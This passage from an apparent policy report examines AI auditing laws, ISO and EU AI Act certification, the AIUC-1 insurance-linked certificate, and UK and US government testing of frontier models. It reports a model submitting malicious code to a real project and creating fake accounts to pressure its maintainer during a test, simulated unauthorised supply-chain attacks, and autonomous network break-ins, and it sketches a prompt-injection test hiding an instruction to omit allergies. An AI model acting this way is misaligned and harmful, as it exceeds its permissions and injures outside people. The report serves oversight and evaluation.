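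Under an earlier version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law lets courts treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This is an improvement, because a certificate that protected developers from lawsuits would have given them a strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier.

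AB 1405 is closer to plain registration. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which SB 813 defines as one that examines controls needed to comply with state law. A voluntary assessment of a model's dangerous abilities would probably not meet that definition. Auditors must put their registration numbers in their advertisements, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Accountants are exempt from some of the duties, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

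The legislature also weakened a rule on auditors working for the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the digest, the final law prohibits them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and from having relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore join a company soon after finishing a favourable report on it.

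A register also costs money to run. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version.

#### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in regulating the auditors. Its assessments by licensed organisations would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its proposed tests and methods to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department and show that it is independent of the AI industry.

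A licensed auditor would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay bad news. Each report would have to describe any limits on the auditor's access. The developer would publish a redacted version, but federal officials could read the full text and review redactions that seemed too broad. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's use.

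The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. This resembles the repeated readings in Gujarat, though the bill does not require repeating a fixed or random share of assessments. An organisation would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This would give auditors a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many to protect themselves.

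But the bill shields licensed organisations from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An insurer that had paid for a billion dollars of property damage could recover nothing from a careless auditor. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would accept unlimited liability for someone else's model. But protecting them even from claims of gross negligence goes too far, because it leaves losing the licence as almost the only sanction for careless work.

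### Private auditors under public oversight

Supporters of private auditing argue that auditors can adapt faster than legislation. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge safety frameworks instead of writing technical standards into law. Auditors could then change their tests as models change. Private organisations may also find it easier than governments to recruit specialists, who are scarce and expensive. New York State's AI office had no full-time staff until September 2026.

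Outside assessors could also reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews and bring in different expertise, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Public oversight is meant to preserve these benefits by removing auditors who abuse their position.

But oversight works only if the agency does its job, and New York City's experience is discouraging. A licensing office that reads the auditors' paperwork but never repeats their tests could easily end up like Gujarat's regulator before the experiment, which received worthless reports from certified auditors.

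The small market also makes discipline harder. If three organisations hold licences and one assesses half the industry, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence because that would leave several developers without an auditor. An auditor with only four possible clients can also hardly afford to lose one. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's own auditors report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed organisations, which would at least make these problems visible.

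Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private organisation would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. It would have to judge, for example, whether faster drug discovery is worth a small chance of a deliberate epidemic. It may be well qualified to estimate that chance, but it has no special authority to decide for everybody whether to accept it. The government would approve its methods in advance, which helps, but elected officials should probably set the threshold themselves.

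Industry's objections are more practical. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft of the federal bill. An analysis of AB 1405 for the California Assembly records a software trade group's concern that audits are costly and the field is still developing. The cost argument is weak for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI but much stronger for a small vendor of hospital software. The field's immaturity is a problem for everyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very difficult to build, so even an honest, well-paid auditor will reach a poor conclusion if the test is inadequate. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise conclude that California needs to strengthen its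 capacity for evaluation and assessment.

None of the 2026 measures takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, though doing so was central to the Gujarat reform. Illinois could make this change fairly easily. It will already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, so the legislature could have the state collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors. Because so few organisations are qualified, the state might match auditors to developers by expertise rather than at random, and rotate them every few years.

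## Certification against standards

An auditor and a developer usually negotiate what an audit will cover. Certification uses requirements that a committee has already written and published, so every applicant faces the same ones. Certifiers may also have to satisfy a body that checks them, a requirement few AI auditors face yet.

### From standard to certificate

The best-known standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. Private certification companies, not these two organisations, certify against the standard. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can confirm that a certification company is competent and impartial by examining its procedures and watching some of its assessors at work.

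The certifier inspects the applicant and issues a certificate once the applicant has corrected any serious failings. The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier visits at least once a year during that time and repeats the full assessment before the certificate expires. A company can sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should check who approved the certifier.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers and is meant to ensure that they are competent and rigorous (ISO, 2025). An assessor with years of experience inspecting factories may never have seen a fine-tuning log. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market. Accreditation bodies can use the standard as their criteria, according to iTeh Standards'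 *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025).

Audits of the most advanced AI developers have no comparable system yet. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for these auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They modelled their proposal on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A management-system certificate means that an organisation has the required procedures and appeared to follow them when the assessor visited. A kettle factory with excellent procedures can still make a badly designed kettle. A product certificate covers an item, such as a type of kettle whose samples passed a set of electrical tests.

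ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. The general rules for certifiers forbid certified companies from putting the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because customers might think someone had tested the product. So if a salesperson tells the hospital that its summariser is "ISO 42001 certified", the certificate does not support that claim.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 assessor examines

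ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and possible effects on people, and review its own performance. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from, setting criteria for testing a system and deciding when to keep event logs. The organisation can leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it explains why. None of the controls requires hashes or an append-only log, but keeping tamper-evident records would make some controls easier to satisfy.

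The assessor would first read the hospital vendor's policies and check that the vendor was ready for a full assessment. On a later visit, the assessor would interview staff and look at a sample of records. For one release of the summariser, the assessor might check that somebody had assessed the risks, that the test results were on file and that the right manager had approved the release.

Small samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose the vendor made 100 releases and skipped the approval for ten of them. An assessor who picks five releases at random has a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one without approval. Picking 20 raises the chance to about 90 per cent but takes four times as long. If the vendor suggests which releases to look at, the calculation no longer applies.

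The time available for an audit therefore matters a good deal. ISO's table of contents for ISO/IEC 42006 includes a mandatory annex on calculating audit time, followed by nine pages of examples. Other headings cover conflicts of interest, technical competence, sampling at organisations with several sites, special audits, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate, but no heading covers testing a model.

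This is reasonable for a management standard, but it means the certificate does not state how well any model performs. The vendor sets its own criteria for the summariser. If the vendor decided that 70 per cent was good enough for a first draft, documented its reasons and followed its own approval process, a score of 70 per cent would not prevent certification. The assessor might question a criterion that left out an obvious risk, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no minimum score for clinical summaries or anything else.

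A certificate also has a scope, which lists the activities and sites the assessor examined. A vendor could have its appointment software certified but leave out the team that makes the summariser. Its website might still advertise the certification without mentioning the omission, so the hospital should ask for the certificate and read the scope.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate settles none of the five kinds of claim about a model. It gives the hospital some reason to expect that the vendor keeps records and will respond to error reports. That is useful to know about a supplier, but the hospital still has to trust the certifier's diligence and the records that nobody sampled.

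### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk system. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or marking exams | the provider |
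| Biometrics, with full use of harmonised standards | the provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, without full use of harmonised standards | a notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

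Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* sets out the choice for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The European Commission's *Article 43* says this choice depends on applying harmonised standards or "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can issue itself. If police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body, according to the legal text on SpringLex.

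For the other listed uses, the law involves no outside body. Under the procedure described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark, the general sign of compliance with EU product rules, on the system. The person who decides whether hiring software meets the rules on data and accuracy may therefore work for the company that sells it.

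A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can access the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. This is a weakness, because an assessor who sees only documents and outputs may not know what those means have missed. A certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products.

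If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE mark, so buyers can check. The mark looks much the same without the number, and probably few buyers know the difference.

The hospital's summariser falls outside this system as long as the vendor sells it only for paperwork. If the vendor sold it to help doctors diagnose patients, it would probably count as a medical device, and most diagnostic software must be assessed by a notified body. A vendor that wants to avoid an outside assessment therefore has a reason to market its product only for paperwork, even if it expects doctors to use it for diagnosis.

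### Changes in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed parts of the conformity assessment. Some systems have a listed use and are also part of a regulated product. For example, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency may also be a medical device. The provider of such a system must now follow the product law's procedure, so it cannot avoid a notified body by using the self-assessment available for the listed use.

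Few organisations were ready to assess AI when the rules were originally due to apply. Notified bodies that assess products such as medical devices can therefore assess the AI in them without a new designation, provided that an authority has already checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. These bodies must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This is a sensible way to avoid a bottleneck, but the first assessors may have much more experience with such products than with AI.

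Manufacturers of some products can avoid an outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards for the product. Under the amended Act, they can do so for a product containing AI only if they also follow harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI system. They do not have to use a notified body just because the product contains AI.

The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office a role in outside assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The new rule will mainly affect biometric systems, because the other listed uses need no outside assessment and the AI Office has no authority over most AI in regulated products. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take the work away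 if the body performs badly. The provider therefore appears to lose the choice of assessor, though it still pays the notified body directly.

Smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. The amendment does not lower the requirements themselves, but an assessor who receives a shorter file will need to ask more questions.

### Missing standards

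Certification depends on standards, most of which do not exist yet. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. They missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which now start to apply in December 2027.

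The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The remaining standards were still in development in October.

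EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's quality management, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). It does not give a presumption that a system is accurate, robust or trained on suitable data, because those requirements are in other articles. The first harmonised standard for AI therefore covers the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and the standards that deal more directly with the product are still missing.

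If neither the missing standards nor common specifications arrive by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess their systems, because the Act doesn't let them do it themselves without one or the other. But a provider of hiring software can assess its own system whether or not a standard exists. The Act requires that system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard the provider has to decide what that means.

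Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards are being developed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because a committee that defines an acceptable error rate makes a decision about public safety, and companies with products to sell can more easily afford to send experts to its meetings than patient groups can.

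General-purpose models, such as the one the summariser uses, have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not give developers the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

### A certificate linked to insurance

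AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers standards, audits and liability insurance together, as Fortune (2025) reported at its launch. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares the idea to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of the manufacturer. Insurers have supported product testing before, including crash tests and safety tests for electrical appliances.

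Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment, AIUC-1 includes tests of the agent itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped to develop the standard, lists these risks among those tested:

- hallucinations, in which the agent makes something up;
- prompt injections, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions;
- leaks of data;
- unsafe use of tools, such as sending a file to the wrong person;
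- harmful answers.

For the hospital, a prompt injection test might use a referral letter with an instruction in white text to leave out the patient's allergies. A test for data leaks might ask the agent about another patient's notes.

According to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, an auditor also reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Sensiba calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents. That may be right, but Sensiba has a financial interest in the claim because it sells the audits.

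A certificate based on such tests is much better evidence about a product than one based on procedures alone, but it applies only to the agent as AIUC tested it. ElevenLabs, which provides voice agents, obtained both the certificate and insurance, and businesses use its technology to run more than three million agents. Each business can give its agents different instructions and tools, so tests of ElevenLabs' own setup cannot show how every agent will behave.

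The same company, AIUC, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. It also helps applicants fix problems before it tests them. The general ISO rules for management-system certifiers prohibit this kind of consultancy because certifiers would later have to judge their own advice. The applicant has some discretion over what the assessment covers and chooses the auditor who reviews the documents, which creates a risk of leniency.

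Insurance could partly correct these incentives. If AIUC certified unsafe agents and then had to pay for the damage, it would lose money, whereas an ordinary certifier might lose only its reputation. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and what the policy excludes. An insurer can also protect itself with low payment limits or high premiums, neither of which makes an agent safer. Published data on claims by certified and uncertified companies would show whether the tests predict losses, but the scheme is probably too new to have enough claims for a useful comparison.

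### Older certificates and performance

AI certification is too new to show whether certified companies make better systems, but older management standards have a longer history. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a sample of nearly 1,000 companies to compare Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the surviving adopters had faster growth in sales, jobs and wages. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

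This is an encouraging result for the companies, but the study did not measure whether their products improved. The cause of the growth is also uncertain. Levine and Toffel matched companies on observable characteristics, but ambitious managers may be more likely to seek a certificate and to expand. Some of the growth may also have come from customers who would buy only from certified suppliers.

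In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, and found that some did not follow it consistently in their daily work. Facilities that followed it thoroughly had better environmental performance. The standard's procedures therefore seem to help facilities that use them, but an outsider who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether a facility does.

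Both studies are about management systems in ordinary industry, and AI companies may differ. But the gap between having a procedure and following it seems unlikely to be smaller at companies that release new versions every few weeks.

#### The PIP breast implants

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how certification that relies on documents can fail. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, assessed PIP's quality system and the design file for its breast implants, which allowed PIP to sell them with a CE mark. The file described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that it mixed itself.

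TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory several times over the years without discovering this. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming, and staff hid the industrial silicone and the records of it. The French medicines regulator found the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

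A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have noticed the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. Comparing an AI developer's logged tests with its computing bills is the same kind of check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only when there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it too, but a French appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

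A hash chain would have preserved PIP's false file without revealing that it was false. Testing an implant from a shop or a hospital would have been much more useful, because PIP could not have swapped its contents before an inspector's visit. EU law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies is weaker in that it does not require surprise visits, although it requires periodic audits and allows extra tests. An assessor could get some of the same benefit cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating part of the test without telling the provider. This should be routine, because a provider of online software can change its product far more easily than PIP could change an implant.

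### The case for certification

Even an imperfect certificate can make it easier to compare suppliers. If three vendors each send a hospital a safety report based on their own criteria, someone has to work out whether the reports mean the same thing. Certificates against one standard are at least based on the same requirements. They don't rank the vendors, though, because a vendor that barely passed gets the same certificate as one that did very well.

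Small buyers gain most from certification. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, note that a car manufacturer can demand extensive certificates from its suppliers, while a start-up using a large company's AI model usually has to accept the terms it is offered. They argue that compulsory outside assessment of general-purpose models would give smaller companies credible information they could never get on their own. The cost would be minimal for a developer that spends millions or billions on training.

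They also ask why AI models should be exempt from outside assessment when syringes and boilers need it. PIP's defective implants needed it too, so the comparison does not show that such assessment always works. The PIP case suggests that assessors should inspect the product as well as the paperwork, not that medical devices would be safer without outside assessment.

A standard also sets a minimum. Most vendors are not committing fraud, and many of their failings are mundane. A small software company may have no procedure for reporting errors or no record of who approved the last release, and it will probably fix such problems before an assessor arrives. Certification can prompt these fixes even though the assessor could not catch a determined liar.

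Certification can have legal consequences that an ordinary audit lacks. A provider that sells a high-risk system without a conformity assessment breaks the law. A company that gives a notified body misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two. If the certificate is voluntary, the hospital can write consequences into its contract, such as a right to cancel if the certifier withdraws the certificate.

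The hospital could learn more from certificates that covered performance in its own field. A standard for clinical summaries might allow at most one missed allergy in 10,000 notes and require a certifier to test this on notes the vendor has never seen. The committee would have to agree on the number, and somebody would have to check that the test notes resembled the ones doctors write.

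## Testing by governments

Certifiers need applicants' fees, and auditors usually need a developer's permission to see more than the public product. Taxpayers fund a government tester, so it loses no income by reporting bad results, and a legislature can give it the right to demand access to a model. It can also use secret information. For example, an agency that tracks hostile hackers can design a test based on their methods without publishing what it knows.

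In practice, most government testers have only some of these advantages. The best-known ones, in the United Kingdom and the United States, rely on developers' voluntary cooperation and cannot block a release. They also focus on national security threats, so the hospital could not learn from their results whether its summariser leaves out drug allergies.

### How the British and American institutes test

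The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. It tests some models shortly before release. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety document for the model on 17 November and the Institute published its report on 1 December, so for about two weeks early customers could read OpenAI's account but not the Institute's.

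For hacking tests, the Institute may ask for a model with its safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack a network, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded. Safeguards can also fail, and some customers get fewer of them. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a less restricted model for vetted security specialists, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A test without safeguards doesn't measure how well they work, so that requires a second test on the configuration the public uses.

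Results can also differ between versions of a model with the same name. In the Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had passed, so the improvement was probably real.

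The Institute sees hacking skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An update sold as a coding improvement may therefore need a new security test.

The AI Security Institute publishes enough detail for readers to do some checking of their own. For its first test of Mythos Preview, it reported the number of attempts, the average number of steps completed and how performance changed with the amount of text the model processed. It also publishes findings that developers may not welcome, such as its September report that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

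The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The new agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes. The tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

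The centre has few resources and little protection from politics. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British Institute's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

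Some critics fear that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think the new arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened a finding while the centre publishes nothing. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make it harder for an administration to close the centre, though not necessarily to influence it.

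Government tests can cause harm. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The Institute says no harm resulted. In October it published an update on changes to its test security and the work that remained.

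### The December 2026 hacking test

The Institute's newest simulation, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The Institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

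Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its attempts that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence, but compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent.

The conditions of the test limit what these results mean:

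| Condition | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | whether a member of the public could get the same help |
| No security team watching | whether defenders would notice the attack and stop it |
| Extra starting access, from a setup error | whether the models could have broken in from outside |
| Smaller network than most companies have, without cloud systems or real users | whether a larger one would be easier to enter or harder to search |

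The setup error probably matters most to a company that wants to know how exposed it is. The models had no login details, but they started with more access to internal systems than the Institute intended, roughly as if an intruder had already got in. The Institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. If it had not disclosed the error, readers would have had no reason to doubt that the models had broken in from outside.

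The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The Institute also calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this network required. That is a fair description of the models' abilities, but the results do not establish a minimum for what a criminal could do with the public version against a company that monitors its network.

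Some conditions get lost when other people repeat a result. Constantin's headline gives five hours, the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, but the article itself gives a median of 15.4 hours.

The test also shows that specialists' time is scarcer than computing power. At the median price of $168 a run, 12 runs cost about $2,000 in computing, while designing, building and securing the network took five months. The Institute had expected the test to remain difficult for longer, but two models now solve it every time, so it can show little more than whether a later model is faster or cheaper. A government that wants useful tests next year has to keep paying specialists to build new ones.

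The results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest risk rating for hacking, "Critical". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. In August it had said it was delaying its forthcoming Astra model because safety testing had found hacking abilities. OpenAI chose the delay and the release conditions itself, and the Institute could not have imposed either.

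### The American review window

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second route for government testing in the United States. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. These partners then get early access so they can improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals only as organisations that need better protection from hackers, and does not address their need as buyers to know how good a model is.

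An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The 30 days it allows is a maximum, and nothing in the order requires a developer to wait for officials to finish, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

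Commercial pressure could make the scheme less voluntary in practice. Banks and public agencies may prefer models that have been through it, and TechTarget suggests that companies with government contracts may face an unofficial requirement to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order builds "significant institutional architecture" although it is formally voluntary. A later government that wanted compulsory tests would already have a benchmark and people who know how to run it.

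The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not publish the document or the test metrics, or say when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

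Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train on them and attackers could learn from them. There seems to be much less reason to keep the rules of a voluntary scheme secret. A buyer who cannot read the rules does not know what it means for a model to have gone through the process.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

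### Legal powers in the European Union and China

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement. It can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a requirement faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

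However, the Act doesn't require the AI Office to test a model before release. Developers of the most powerful models carry out their own evaluations, and the Office can investigate when something looks wrong. This gives it more power than the British Institute, but it might not use that power until millions of people are using a model. Withdrawal also works poorly for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

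China tests public chatbots before release, and its internet regulator can withhold the filing number they need. Of the governments discussed here, only China's routinely uses such a veto over general chatbots. But the tests mainly cover prohibited content, so passing them is little evidence that a model could not help a hacker.

| Scheme | Does the developer have to take part? | Can officials keep a model off the market? |
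|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | no | no |
| US centre and review window | no | no |
| EU AI Office | yes, if the Office investigates | yes, normally after release |
| China's filing procedure | yes, for public services | yes, before release |

International promises are weaker than any of these laws. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so a company that never invited a tester could argue that it had kept its promise. A stronger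 commitment would state which models are covered, who tests them and how long before release, and what happens after a bad result.

### How drugs and aircraft differ

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company has to submit evidence, normally from controlled trials, that the drug works and is safe enough for its intended use. FDA staff can reanalyse the data and inspect the factories. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. In Britain and the United States, the developer of an AI model decides whether to release it, even when the evidence is inconclusive.

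Aircraft manufacturers likewise have to show that a new design meets published safety rules before it can carry passengers. This system also depends on the regulator checking designs itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the checking of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused flight-control software to push their noses down. The agency's power to refuse approval was of little use because its officials did not understand how dangerous the software was.

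Cars are probably a closer comparison for AI. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests some of them, publishes the results and can order a recall. The American centre offers hospitals choosing a model no equivalent of the crash-test results that car buyers can look up.

These products all differ somewhat from a general-purpose AI model. A drug has a stated use and a fixed composition, so a trial can measure whether patients recover. The same AI model can summarise notes, write software and advise a teenager, and no single trial covers all three. AI models also change faster than drugs. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol as its top model in July 2026 and had changed its top model twice more by mid-November.

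### Whether release should depend on a government test

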